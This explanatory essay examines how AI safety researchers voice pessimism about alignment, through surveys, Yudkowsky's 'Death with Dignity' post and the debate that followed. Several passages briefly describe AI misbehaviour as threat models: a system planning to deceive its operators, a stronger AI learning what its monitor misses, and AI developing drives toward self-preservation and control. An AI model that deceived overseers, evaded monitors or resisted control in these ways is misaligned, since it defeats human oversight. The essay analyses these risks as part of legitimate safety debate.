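# Talking About Hopelessness in AI Safety: Candour, Its Costs, and Proposed Norms

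## What is being argued about, and who is arguing

AI alignment is the problem of making advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or humanity intend. Many of the people who work on it doubt that anyone will solve it before AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and some of them think failure is almost certain. For years they have argued over whether to say so, to whom, and in what words. The best-known statement of hopelessness is a 2022 post by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The argument is about speech and its effects, so two people who agree on the odds can still disagree about whether to share them with a student who is about to choose a career.

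Most of the public argument takes place on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the EA Forum. The EA Forum serves the effective altruism (EA) movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The phrase "AI safety community" refers to the researchers, funders, students and forum writers who work on or discuss catastrophic risk from AI.

The case for pessimism starts with oversight. Developers can correct a system's behaviour as long as people can tell good behaviour from bad, and with today's systems they mostly can. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, describes present work as alignment "on easy mode" because no model is really superhuman yet. Once a system reasons better than its overseers, they may no longer be able to judge what it is doing, and a bad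 enough failure at that stage would leave nobody able to learn from it. Many people in the field therefore expected, through most of the 2010s, to have only one try, and Yudkowsky still fears that there will be too little time for practice runs. Pessimism also depends on "timelines", the term researchers use for their estimates of when AI of a given capability will arrive. Someone with short timelines can be very pessimistic about a problem she thinks is entirely solvable with thirty more years of work.

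The people in the argument have different things at stake. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is at the pessimistic end. Funders have to decide which projects might help, and independent researchers depend on their grants for a living. Staff at laboratories such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to make their own employers' systems safe, so a claim that the problem is hopeless is partly a judgment on them. The argument also involves students and newcomers. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports that most of the alignment researchers who answered its questionnaire were under 30, and only about 40% had spent two years or more in the field.

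### Four things "it's hopeless" can mean

A speaker who calls the situation hopeless may be giving a pessimistic estimate, such as "I think there is an 80% chance that AI kills us all." People in the field call this figure their p(doom), the probability they put on AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The estimate does not reveal the speaker's mood. It is also less exact than it looks, because it depends on what the speaker assumes about everyone else's efforts. Transformer reports two similar figures that reflect very different outlooks. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, puts the chance of AI-caused extinction at 5–8% even if alignment research makes no further progress. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, has written that existential risk from misalignment could come down to 7% if there is political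 will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety.

Plan criticism is the claim that a particular research approach will fail, for example that using a weaker AI to watch a stronger one won't work because the stronger one will learn what its monitor misses. Someone who says this may be optimistic about other approaches, and the proper reply is an argument or an experiment. In practice, plan criticism can be hard to distinguish from general hopelessness. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked EA Forum readers whether robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of text. Michael Dickens replied that he expected no current approach to work, and that whatever does work, if anyone ever finds it, will be completely different. His reply left room for a plan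 that nobody has yet proposed, but a hurried reader will remember only that he dismissed the current ones.

Somebody who says "I sit down to work and can't see why I should bother" is reporting despair, in the sense of a feeling that nothing one does can help. People can feel it whatever their forecast. The AE Studio data hint at how much temperament and forecast can differ. The questionnaire included items on general optimism ("I see myself as someone who is an optimist"), and the analysts found a cluster of extremely optimistic people among the leaders of alignment organisations, although the sample as a whole thought the field was off track.

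Another kind of statement is advice to stop working, such as "Go and do something else with the years you have left." A low estimate of the odds of survival justifies this advice only with a further premise, either that the work makes no difference or that something else would do more good. A person who puts the odds at one in twenty might think that raising them to one in fifteen was the best possible use of a life. Optimists can reach the same advice. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at Redwood Research and FAR.AI, quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because, as he told Transformer, there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He expects current strategies to be enough.

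Many arguments begin when a listener mistakes one of these statements for another. The LessWrong post *Reflections on My Own Missing Mood* complains that pessimists who treat the crisis as virtually unsolvable "doom us to a future where little action is taken". Here the writer hears an estimate as advice to stop. The post also asks, more carefully, that nobody whose p(doom) is below 95% *on the assumption that people act* leave others with the opposite impression. If pessimists always stated that conditional figure, some of the misunderstanding would go away.

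*Consider chilling out in 2028* contains a different mishearing. It grants that there is sound logic in AI pessimists' arguments, and a real concern, but suspects that their desperate tone comes from an unexamined fear that they then find confirmed in the world. This may well be true of some of them, but it has no bearing on whether their estimate is right, and someone who offers a forecast and hears an explanation of their psychology will probably conclude that nobody was listening. The opposite error is to lecture a colleague on probabilities when he says that he can't see the point of coming in any more.

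### How common pessimism is

The answer depends on which of these things one asks about, as the 2024 survey shows. AE Studio, a for-profit company with its own alignment projects, recruited about 125 alignment researchers through forum posts and promised a $40 donation for each eligible respondent. Participants rated two versions of each statement on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For example, they first rated "I think that alignment research is on track to solve alignment" and later rated a version about what the alignment community as a whole believes (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*).

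The researchers generally did not think the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people in every area). Berg and colleagues show the spread of answers in a chart but give no percentage in the text. On a related item, they report that more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

Respondents overestimated their peers' pessimism. Most did not expect AGI within five years but thought their peers did. They were also more hopeful about significant alignment progress before AGI than they had predicted their peers would be. That hope is consistent with the verdict on the field, since significant progress is a lower bar than a solution. But if a newcomer had asked these 125 people whether things looked bad, the answer would have depended on how she phrased the question.

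One commenter, who had abandoned the questionnaire partway through, expected that busy senior people had done the same and guessed that the respondents leaned junior. AE Studio answered that about 80% of them had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Those figures rule out the idea that the respondents were hobbyists, but they don't show that researchers who answer forum posts think like those who ignore them. The company also had an interest in finding that the field is off track, because it openly wants the field to pursue neglected approaches. The results are more than two years old, so they are a better record of past opinion than a guide to current opinion.

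Perhaps the most useful finding in the survey is that respondents misjudged their peers' views, because so much of this dispute concerns deference, which means adopting a belief because a respected person holds it, without checking the reasons. AE Studio used a language model to condense the free-text answers, and one complaint in them was that the community is small, insular and too influenced by a few thought leaders. On these figures, a student who adopted the field's pessimism out of respect for its senior members might have adopted a view that most of them did not hold.

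Opinion differs again outside the community. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looks for the beliefs behind public estimates of P(doom), which range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning credentials, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and roughly ten were safety researchers. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents see AI as a controllable tool that will have no drives of its own and that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Others see it as an uncontrollable agent, liable to develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

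In this sample, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Concern is common among AI experts, but it is a much weaker position than a pessimistic estimate. On a scale where 1 means strong disagreement, safety researchers averaged 1.57 for "overstated", against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. That gap is limited evidence, because all nine averages that Field prints for the safety group are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that it had only seven respondents, and most of the group came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

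Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about the arguments. Of the whole sample, 63% had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. That may be right, but people also tend not to read up on arguments they find unpromising, and a single survey cannot establish whether unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern or results from it. Because the response rate was 10%, the survey is a better guide to how expert opinion divides than to how many experts hold each view.

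### Falling estimates, and a dissenter

Some prominent people have since become more hopeful. In January 2026 Dalrymple announced a p(doom) of 5–8%, down from an earlier 40–50%. Transformer gives two main reasons why researchers like him have changed their minds. Models that learn from human text seem to pick up an understanding of human values, which was still an open worry in 2019, and capabilities have grown gradually enough for developers to make mistakes and correct them. Leike, Greenblatt and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic all reply that the hardest part, overseeing systems smarter than people, still lies ahead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. There is no consensus, but Dalrymple's revision shows that a well-informed person's p(doom) can fall by a factor of five or more, which matters to anyone who has planned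 their life around someone else's estimate.

Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, disputes the gloomy view more directly. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, published an interview with him on 2 June 2026, recorded in December 2025. The host, Rob Wiblin, writes that most people in AI safety expect AI systems to acquire goals disastrously at odds with human ones unless somebody makes an enormous effort to prevent it, and he introduces Shah as an exception. Shah considers this outcome plausible but unlikely. He knows of many arguments that it could happen, but none that gives a reason to expect it by default.

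One of those arguments is a worry that developers will accidentally train AI systems to deceive. Shah agrees that they might. But developers currently train models by trial and error on tasks that last a week at most, so he expects the models to seek short-term reward. Seizing power would make sense only for a system with ambitious goals over a much longer horizon, and he sees no strong reason why this kind of training should produce one. He has looked at reported cases of models lying or scheming, and thinks most do not much resemble a competent system with an ambitious goal of its own. He also expects many of the underlying problems to become visible early enough for researchers to work on them. He was already relatively optimistic in 2023, when one of the things that cheered him a little in 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* was that planes don't crash.

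Shah still takes the danger seriously and has worked on it since 2017, and he and Wiblin discuss why success with today's models is weak evidence about superhuman ones. So he has not refuted the pessimists, but he does make it hard to tell a newcomer that all informed people think the situation is hopeless.

### The question at its hardest

It is hardest to know what to say if the pessimists are right. Suppose a first-year researcher asks an older colleague whether her project can work. He thinks it can't, and he has good reasons for thinking the same of nearly every other project. If he tells her, she may switch to a better, more unusual project, or leave research to campaign for a pause. But she may also be left unable to do either, in which case she would hold a true belief and be less useful to herself and others than before. If he keeps quiet, she will go on working energetically at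 something he believes is worthless, without having had a say in the matter.

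## The 2022 "Death with Dignity" post and the replies to it

Yudkowsky spoke of dying with dignity seven months before the post that made the phrase famous. In early September 2021 he took questions about AGI in a chat room from a group of guests, nearly all of them anonymous. MIRI published the transcript that November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. One guest asked how he would reassign researchers if he were their dictator. He said that he didn't know, that the situation looked "incredibly grim", and that he saw no way out through hard work alone. People could hope for a "miracle", meaning a helpful development that violated his expectations, and could prepare for it by "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", the course of events he thought most likely.

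Yudkowsky thought the main obstacle was technical. A careful project that reached AGI first would have between three months and two years before a careless one caught up, and he expected that aligning a system powerful enough to stop the careless one would take longer than that. When a guest asked what dying with more dignity would look like, he suggested persuading the leading companies to publish less and to coordinate instead of racing. He also wanted a group of trusted people who could run large machine-learning projects in private, so that someone could make use of a miracle if one came. He wasn't sure what to try in alignment research himself, and asked what other people were supposed to do in that case.

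Yudkowsky was harsher about the field. He credited Paul Christiano, one of its best-known theorists, with foundational ideas but thought they were all wrong. He thought Chris Olah, who studies what happens inside neural networks, was on a path to something important but would get there far too late. Beyond them and a few others, he saw "a vast desert" of work that seemed to him "mostly fake or pointless or predictable", and he thought more money would just produce more of it.

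One guest objected that people solve big problems by solving many small ones. Yudkowsky replied that he would value small problems as much as anyone if there were decades to work on them, and that the guest probably expected AGI later and thought alignment was easier. Steve Omohundro, who chose to use his own name, proposed running AI systems only with mathematical proofs that their behaviour stays within safe limits. Yudkowsky asked what the theorem would be, since the provable facts about a vast array of numbers have little to do with whether the system is trying to harm anybody. In both exchanges he gave a reason that the other person could dispute. He gave far less support for his remark about the desert, which caused most of the anger.

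### The researchers' objections

In the comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi posted what he called a rant. He wrote that almost every researcher he knew outside a core group at MIRI thought it was possible, if perhaps very hard, to align systems built much like today's ("prosaic" alignment). He had never seen a good argument that it was impossible, and he thought MIRI's view was given extra weight because its people had founded the field. He was tired of explaining to stressed newcomers that they did not have to master decision theory first. Other researchers then wrote to him privately to say they were just as annoyed. Some felt that people had dismissed their results as trivial, even though those results had surprised everyone, including the researchers themselves.

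Several replies tried to identify what the two sides disagreed about. One commenter compared Yudkowsky to a man worried about ageing whose new allies keep offering him cancer treatments, which might work but would still leave him to die of ageing. Another pointed out that "doomed" doesn't mean "impossible", because a method can be sound and still arrive too late. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, argued that researchers should feel free to think their own field is in a bad state, since social pressure against saying so helps keep many fields unhealthy. He wanted critics to answer Yudkowsky on the substance. His argument is a fair defence of Yudkowsky's right to make the remark, but it doesn't help a researcher find out which of her papers is fake or why.

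"Predictable" is the easiest of the three adjectives to check, and some people did. Rohin Shah reviewed his own papers and found only two for which he could have predicted, at the start, the results of the first algorithm he tried. He had intended one as communication from the beginning. The other reported baseline results for a later project on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and became his most-cited AI paper. Another commenter had the opposite experience with the research group Ought, which tested whether people could solve problems by dividing them into pieces. He had been confident that the participants would mostly fail to coordinate, and from what he heard, they did. These few cases cannot establish how much of a field is predictable, but they focus the argument on particular papers, where a claim can be shown to be wrong.

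Shimi later apologised for his tone. He had taken "fake" to mean that researchers were knowingly pretending, but now thought Yudkowsky meant something closer to going through the motions of trying. He also regretted making it more unpleasant for MIRI to share its views. Another commenter called the apology "an unhealthy obeisance", arguing that Yudkowsky's writing habitually lowers the standing of people who disagree with him.

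The transcript also includes a warning about pessimism from Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher. He had reminded Yudkowsky that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible won't try it. Yudkowsky added a preface granting the point. He thought some of the leading people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world, and that even a year's delay was worth having. A reader of the published version still found it "overwhelmingly pessimistic in a way that is not helpful", because nothing in it told anyone what to do. The reply was that people have to understand the situation before they can work out a response, and that Yudkowsky thought the odds of success were low but not negligible. Less than five months later, his "Death with Dignity" post made the second claim hard to maintain.

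### The post of 1 April 2022

Yudkowsky titled the post "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He begins by saying that humanity obviously will not solve alignment, or even try very hard. Since survival is unattainable, he writes, people should shift their focus to helping humanity die with slightly more dignity.

In Yudkowsky's main example, Olah's research succeeds well enough for somebody at DeepMind to warn that a new system may be planning to deceive its operators. Managers ask what to do, but nobody knows how to build a system that won't. They carry on because the warning is uncertain and competitors are close behind, and the troublesome signal soon disappears. Everyone dies, but Yudkowsky thinks humanity dies with more dignity if somebody gave the warning than if nobody had tried.

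Yudkowsky gives this vivid story as a reason for pessimism, but he offers little argument in the post that events must go this way. One reader in the thread had seen a private draft in which Yudkowsky listed his reasons, and said he would have given several months of his life to read it. Most readers had to wait two months for those reasons, until a version of the list came out in June 2022.

Yudkowsky changes the goal to motivate people. Doubling a chance of survival that is close to zero leaves it close to zero, and people find it hard to work for that, but they can obtain dignity. He also admits to a "subtext", which is that the effort to die with dignity may save humanity if people try hard enough and he turns out to be wrong about something in a way that makes the problem easier. He tells readers not to hope for this too much, because when engineers misunderstand rocketry, their rocket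 usually explodes sooner and seldom flies better than planned.

The rest of the post is a series of questions and answers. He rejects the idea that dignity means accepting death without a fight, since giving up would not improve anyone's chances. He had burned himself out to some degree in earlier years, and was now working a little less hard and being kinder to himself. He also recommends that people have their breakdowns in private or with a trusted friend rather than scream in the streets, because public panic makes others associate a true belief with people who cannot control themselves.

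He spends much longer on two temptations. The first is to adopt a clever scheme and assume it will work because otherwise everyone dies. People who reason this way, he says, make another such assumption when they meet the next unwelcome fact, and soon they are planning for a world that has almost no chance of being the real one. He discounts such schemes heavily. A scheme that seems certain to work, even to him, may have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seems to have a 40% chance has none. He cites no track record for either figure. Discounting is a sound rule of thumb for complicated, untested engineering, but the exact amount is a matter of temperament.

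The second temptation is to do something unethical because the stakes are so high, such as lying about how much hope there is to raise money or keep people calm. Yudkowsky compares this to robbing a bank to help the poor. He argues that a person who can properly foresee consequences also counts the damage to banks, trust and the reputation of the cause, and so doesn't need a separate rule against robbery. He thinks people who overlook this damage should stop calculating and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong. He adds that good people who lie destroy their ability to coordinate, and that acting unethically is particularly foolish when the world will end anyway.

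### What a dignity point measures

Yudkowsky then measures dignity in humanity's log odds of survival. If *p* is the chance of survival, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds in bits are the base-2 logarithm of that ratio. Doubling the odds therefore adds one bit, whatever the starting odds. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% changes the odds from 1:99 to 1:49, a gain of 1.01 bits. Raising it from 50% to about 67% changes the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, a gain of one bit.

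| Chance of survival at the start | After gaining one bit | Percentage points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 |

A person at the top of that table who thinks in percentages will see no point in working, even though her work is worth as much as anyone's when measured in bits. Measuring in bits is reasonable because successive gains add up. Seven projects that each double the odds would take humanity from 1% to about 56%. The first adds one percentage point and the seventh adds 17, but the seventh adds that much only because of the other six. A small first improvement is worth much more if others will follow, and a researcher who looks only at percentages will undervalue it.

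Bits are a poor guide to how much is at stake, though. With roughly eight billion people alive, a bit that raises the chance of survival by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, while a bit that raises it by 17 points saves about 1.3 billion. Yudkowsky's own effort followed the percentages. He writes that he fought hardest when survival looked like an even bet, because effort mattered most then. This fits the mathematics, since a small change in the log odds moves the probability about 25 times as far at 50% as it does at 1%. He says he eased off later, although each bit still counted for as much dignity as before.

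The log-odds scale also fails when the chance of survival is exactly zero, because the log odds are then minus infinity and no project can earn anything. Yudkowsky's joke about a project that doubles the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%" therefore makes sense only if he is rounding. The difference between a tiny chance and none mattered to one reader. The thought of dying soon made this person more inclined to leave a well-paid job and look for ways to prevent catastrophe, but if the chance of success was *literally* 0%, turning to art seemed likelier.

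Nobody can measure whether a paper on neural networks doubled humanity's odds of survival or left them unchanged, so in practice people award dignity points to themselves or receive them from someone they admire.

### The joke

The last question in the post is whether it is an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answers, calling it a preview of what he might need to say later if things get that desperate. The imaginary questioner is relieved, then confused, and asks which mental world to live in. Yudkowsky replies that the questioner should work out what is true. When the questioner would still rather be told, Yudkowsky says that many serious people think AGI is thirty years away, and that those who find this persuasive will be happier and less disruptive if they keep believing it.

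Yudkowsky introduced the passage as an easy line of retreat for readers who might panic. But in it he offers a comforting falsehood to anyone who wants one, right after several pages of refusing to lie to keep people calm. An attentive reader will see through it, though someone new to his style may not, and several regular readers had trouble too. When one of them praised the post as candid, another replied that "candid" seemed the wrong label, because it had taken so long to decide whether these were Yudkowsky's real thoughts or a guess at his future ones.

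Bensinger tried to clear this up in a comment on the EA Forum, which he said Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had read and endorsed. He said that only the title and the final answer were jokes, that the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, and that figures such as 0% were colloquial. He added that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its researchers to think in terms of dignity or to share Yudkowsky's odds. Bensinger had surveyed people in the field a year earlier, and the five MIRI researchers who replied put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. He warned that five replies might not represent the staff, but three of the five gave humanity roughly a one-in-three chance, far more than the post's word "unattainable" implied.

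Besides objecting to the jokes, the person Bensinger was answering complained that Yudkowsky had grown gloomier without explaining in public what had changed his mind. Yudkowsky also seemed to think that nearly everyone else's approach would fail, and the questioner wondered whether those researchers were supposed to give up or come and work for MIRI. Some of them felt that he had abandoned them. Bensinger replied that nobody should hold a high p(doom) to a stricter standard than a low one. The questioner agreed, but said he had been asking for the reasoning. Bensinger did suggest looking for new approaches, finding ways to understand the models that current methods produce, resolving the big disagreements, and building skilled teams that could take advantage of a surprise. This was more practical guidance than Yudkowsky had given in the post, but it was only available in a comment thread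 on another site.

The joke in the title probably did more damage than the one at the end. More people see a title than read the post, and this one was an announcement, in MIRI's name, of a strategy that MIRI had not adopted.

### Reactions in the thread

The post drew more than 500 comments on LessWrong. One reader wrote that seeing it so strongly upvoted "makes me feel like I'm going crazy". The reader didn't want this kind of content on the site, said it seemed unlikely to make anyone happier or more productive, and asked people who had upvoted it to explain why.

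People who upvoted the post gave such different reasons that the votes are weak evidence of agreement. Some thought the post was true. Some liked its plain speaking or its warnings about ethics, and one wished a hug would help Yudkowsky and upvoted instead. Another put the chance of success at about 30% and disagreed with the post, but upvoted it because they thought people should share their beliefs openly.

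A few readers took the post as a call to work. One had recently read a technical report on alignment and found its strategy unworkable. The report and the post together convinced him that the experts had no idea what to do. He set aside four days to find out whether he could make progress himself, and expected to continue as a hobby. A second had decided to "somewhat radically re-orient my life", and a third no longer felt able to leave the problem to experts. Another commenter, Chris Leong, pointed several people in the thread to courses and to organisations they could talk to. These readers were stating their intentions in the days after a dramatic post, and the thread does not show how many followed through.

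Others took the post badly. One reader, told to face reality without making himself miserable, replied that he could not do both, given his mental constitution. He said that the hero of the story had just announced there was no hope, and that he himself was going drinking. Another reader remembered crying at age three after learning about death, and crying harder years later after concluding that AGI probably would not save anyone now alive. In some ways, though, this reader found the new prospect no worse than what they had expected at three.

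One commenter argued that if aligning AGI is close to hopeless, the way out is to make sure nobody builds it. He gave a serious attempt at this a better than even chance of working. Someone replied that he should first try to win a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous, as an easier test case. The challenge was fair, but the commenter had accepted the bad news about one plan and looked for another, which is what a pessimist should want a listener to do.

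The most defiant answer came from the commenter AI_WAIFU, who opened with an expletive. AI_WAIFU refused to adopt dying with dignity as a goal, whatever the odds, because emotionally it was "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU expected to fight much harder for a future worth wanting than for dignity, and did not want to look back, if humanity survived, on having made dignity the goal. Bensinger liked both the reply and the post. He thought Yudkowsky was guarding against losing touch with reality and AI_WAIFU against losing the will to act, and he advised people to try each attitude and keep whichever worked for them.

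AI_WAIFU objects to the feeling that the word "dignity" carries, not to Yudkowsky's estimate. Another commenter made the same point by proposing that readers replace "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, which would leave the log odds unchanged and might well make the post more inspiring. This seems right, and it suggests that Yudkowsky could have avoided part of the quarrel by choosing a different word. But AI_WAIFU only suspected that other people are motivated in the same way, and some people in the thread aren't.

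### Turner, Ladish and Leahy

Later that April, Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, posted a reply titled *Against Motivation Via Dignity Points*. He objected to the points as a source of motivation, not to facing bad news. When someone in the original thread wrote that life is more joyful without illusions, even when the odds are worse, Turner said this rang true to him, though it had been false during some periods of his life.

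By Yudkowsky's formal definition, an effort that could not possibly have worked earns no dignity, because it doesn't change the odds of survival. Yet he also counts it as more dignified if people make a heroic effort at something that "couldn't actually in real life" work, and he talks about what would look better on humanity's tombstone. A researcher motivated by how her efforts will look may choose a noble failure over a dull project that helps.

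Aiming for points can also lead to different choices about risk than aiming for survival. Suppose humanity's chance is 10%, and a bold campaign is equally likely to raise it to 20% or cut it to 2%. The average is 11%, so someone who cares only about survival should launch the campaign. Someone who imagines looking back on her score should not, because her two possible scores average about 0.6 bits below her current one. Yudkowsky could reply that she should score the campaign in advance, at 11%, which gives her a small gain. That is the correct calculation, but his advice was meant to change what people feel, and people are unlikely to feel the difference between the two ways of scoring.

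The objection is weaker for people who cannot be motivated directly by the goal of survival. A reader commenting on Connor Leahy's defence of the post described three options for someone who cares about survival but thinks nothing will achieve it. They can change their psychology, which rarely works. They can persuade themselves that there is hope, but that false belief will distort their other beliefs about AI. Or they can change their goal to improving the odds, which does less damage. For that person, dignity points may be the least bad choice. The idea can still harm people who dislike it, though the same reader thought it could do little harm because they can ignore it. A frightened student cannot simply choose to be unaffected when the most famous person in the field says that everyone is going to die.

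Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk and computer security, proposed a different slogan in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). In card games, an "out" is a card still in the deck that would turn a losing hand into a winning one. A player who is behind should work out which cards would save her and play as though one of them is coming. This keeps winning as the goal, which answers AI_WAIFU's complaint, without requiring anyone to pretend the odds are better than they are. Ladish's advice is also closer to Yudkowsky's position than the title suggests, because Yudkowsky too wants people to be ready to use a lucky surprise.

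The poker comparison is less helpful for finding the outs. A player with one card to come and nine that would complete her flush knows her chance is nine in 46, or about 20%. Nobody has a comparable count for AI. A researcher might bet on alignment being easier than expected, on rival companies waiting, and on governments cooperating. If each has a 20% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is less than 1%, yet he may feel he has made one reasonable bet. Yudkowsky warns against this habit. One commenter on the original post described a man who devotes his life to building a time machine because the prize is so large, when he could have invented a flying car. Ladish's advice is good if people keep an honest count of their assumptions, and risky otherwise.

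People trying to prevent a catastrophe also have more to lose from a desperate gamble than card players who are already losing, since a reckless act can destroy trust they would need later. Leahy, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture, defended the post mainly for its warning against such acts. One reader paraphrased him as saying that people should raise humanity's odds but avoid rash acts far outside normal behaviour, because "You are not some God who can do the full utilitarian calculus". At least one critic of the post partly changed their mind after hearing Leahy's version.

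Leahy is right about the text, since Yudkowsky devotes much of it to this warning. But AI_WAIFU never proposed robbing a bank, so the defence doesn't answer the complaint about motivation. People can also follow the ethical advice without believing that survival is unattainable. One of Yudkowsky's arguments for the advice is weaker because it depends on that belief. He asks why anybody should break their ethics if doing so won't save the world, but somebody who becomes convinced that a particular lie *would* save it loses that reason for honesty. His other argument, that liars cannot coordinate because nobody has grounds to believe them, applies whatever the odds of survival.

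## Arguments for saying plainly that the outlook is bad

A researcher who expects her field to fail can keep that to herself without lying. Pessimists who argue that she should say so have to show that keeping quiet or softening the message does harm of its own.

### Careers and donations

Newcomers and donors rely heavily on what senior people believe. Suppose a donor thinks a research group has a one in ten chance of finding something important, and a campaign for a pause has a one in twenty chance of achieving as much, so she funds the research. If the head of the group privately puts its chance at one in a hundred, and she would have believed him had he told her, then the campaign was the better choice by her own standards, even though she reasoned correctly from what she knew.

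Some people think this happened at MIRI. In a LessWrong thread, a donor complained that Yudkowsky had no workable alignment plan and had "decided to just live off our donations, running out the clock". Another commenter, who put the donor's gift at more than $100,000, tried to explain the anger. From a podcast interview, this commenter understood that Yudkowsky had realised by 2015 that he had no workable plan but did not share this until the 2022 post. The commenter thought a donor could reasonably resent the delay, but that Yudkowsky had done nothing wrong, because nobody has a moral duty to publish a forecast of extinction and MIRI had a clear policy of not sharing information by default. No researcher can promise that a particular donation will make a difference, and MIRI had not promised this.

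A third participant did not read the interview that way. He said that Yudkowsky had never claimed to have a workable plan, in 2015 or at any other time, so there was no secret to disclose. This is a good answer to the charge of deception, since plenty of respectable research groups have no solution to the problem they study, and donors fund them to look for one. But it matters a great deal to donors whether the group still expects to find one. MIRI (2025) says it worked mainly on technical research until about 2022 and then turned to raising the alarm. If its leaders had lost most of their hope in the research several years earlier, their supporters would have wanted to know.

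The claim that nobody owed this disclosure is weaker for an organisation that asks for money and recruits staff than for a private person with a hunch, because the organisation invites people to rely on its judgment. The accusation about motive is harder to sustain. Yudkowsky has said that a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, which did not come through MIRI, was partly meant to leave him freer to speak or change his mind. He also recalled telling MIRI's main funder in 2001 that alignment might be a problem, although the funder had been supporting a plan to build AI as fast as possible. Critics have also made the opposite accusation, that MIRI would lose its income if its leaders decided the risk was low, so an outsider who tries to infer MIRI's beliefs from its financial incentives can reach either conclusion.

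The content of a pessimistic view can matter as much as how pessimistic it is. In a remark that a commenter reposted under the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Yudkowsky wrote that he no longer believed present-day civilisation would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. He thought people would first have to find ways to make humans smarter. Someone who hears only that the field needs more time might spend her career working for a pause without learning that Yudkowsky thinks a pause would do little good unless people used the time for something quite different.

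### Blunt on purpose

Some pessimists say they tried being gentle first. Under MIRI's announcement of its new leadership, a critic asked why the organisation seemed to think open despair was good for it when most organisations do better with good morale. The critic expected that the only possible answer would be that despair reflected the true state of affairs, and objected that feelings do not correspond one-to-one with facts. The critic also noticed that a "Team Optimism" had formed against a "Team Despair", and suspected that people were using their beliefs to show which side they were on.

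Someone replied that this had the order of events backwards. In their account, many optimistic people kept failing to take in the arguments for being less optimistic, or avoided thinking about them, until some pessimists decided to be "extremely blunt/clear until they get it". Opposing teams formed only after that, if they formed at all.

This is one participant's recollection, but the strategy makes sense because listeners tend to hear what they hope to hear in a hedged warning. "There are serious open problems with this approach" could mean that the speaker wants another year of funding or that he expects everyone to die, and a listener who has built her career on the approach will probably assume the first.

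The phrase "until they get it" is less attractive, because it treats disagreement as a failure to understand. Some people who reject the pessimistic case, including Rohin Shah, have studied it for years, and repeating the conclusion more forcefully will not change their minds. The history also leaves the critic's question about morale unanswered. A pessimist can be both blunt and cheerful when saying, "I think this plan has a 2% chance, and here is the step that fails."

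Bluntness may also drive away some of the people the field needs. One commenter on MIRI's 2024 update asked for more people to develop their own angles on alignment, and worried that a "miasma of generalized hopelessness" would make them less likely to try. The worry was about a general mood, not a clear estimate. Because the mood isn't about any particular plan, it gives a newcomer nothing to argue with.

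### Shaded estimates

People also lower their estimates to avoid seeming strange, sometimes without noticing. In 2021 Rob Bensinger published *Existential risk from AI*, the survey of 44 people that supplied the MIRI figures in his defence of the 2022 post. One commenter on it reported realising, after two conversations with people they thought high numbers would put off, that they had unintentionally given uncharacteristically low probabilities for transformative AI (AI that changes society profoundly) arriving within ten years. The commenter had given their true estimates in an earlier, apparently anonymous survey of researchers, but had felt odd giving 65% to outcomes to which they expected reputable colleagues to give only 10%.

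Bensinger thought social pressure mostly pushed people to understate the risk. Scientists sound sober when they call a danger unlikely but worth attention, but sound like crackpots when they call it likely. People with high estimates may also fear causing a panic or being accused of it, and they have more to explain because their view is further from what most people assume. He compared this to the early weeks of 2020, when he thought many scientists and institutions understated the risk of COVID for similar reasons.

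If researchers commonly understate the risk, the effect compounds. Suppose five researchers each believe the risk is 40% but say 20%. A sixth, who believes it is 50%, hears them and decides that 25% is the most she can decently admit to. Each has told a small untruth, and a newcomer who averages the six answers gets about 21%, when the average of their private estimates is about 42%.

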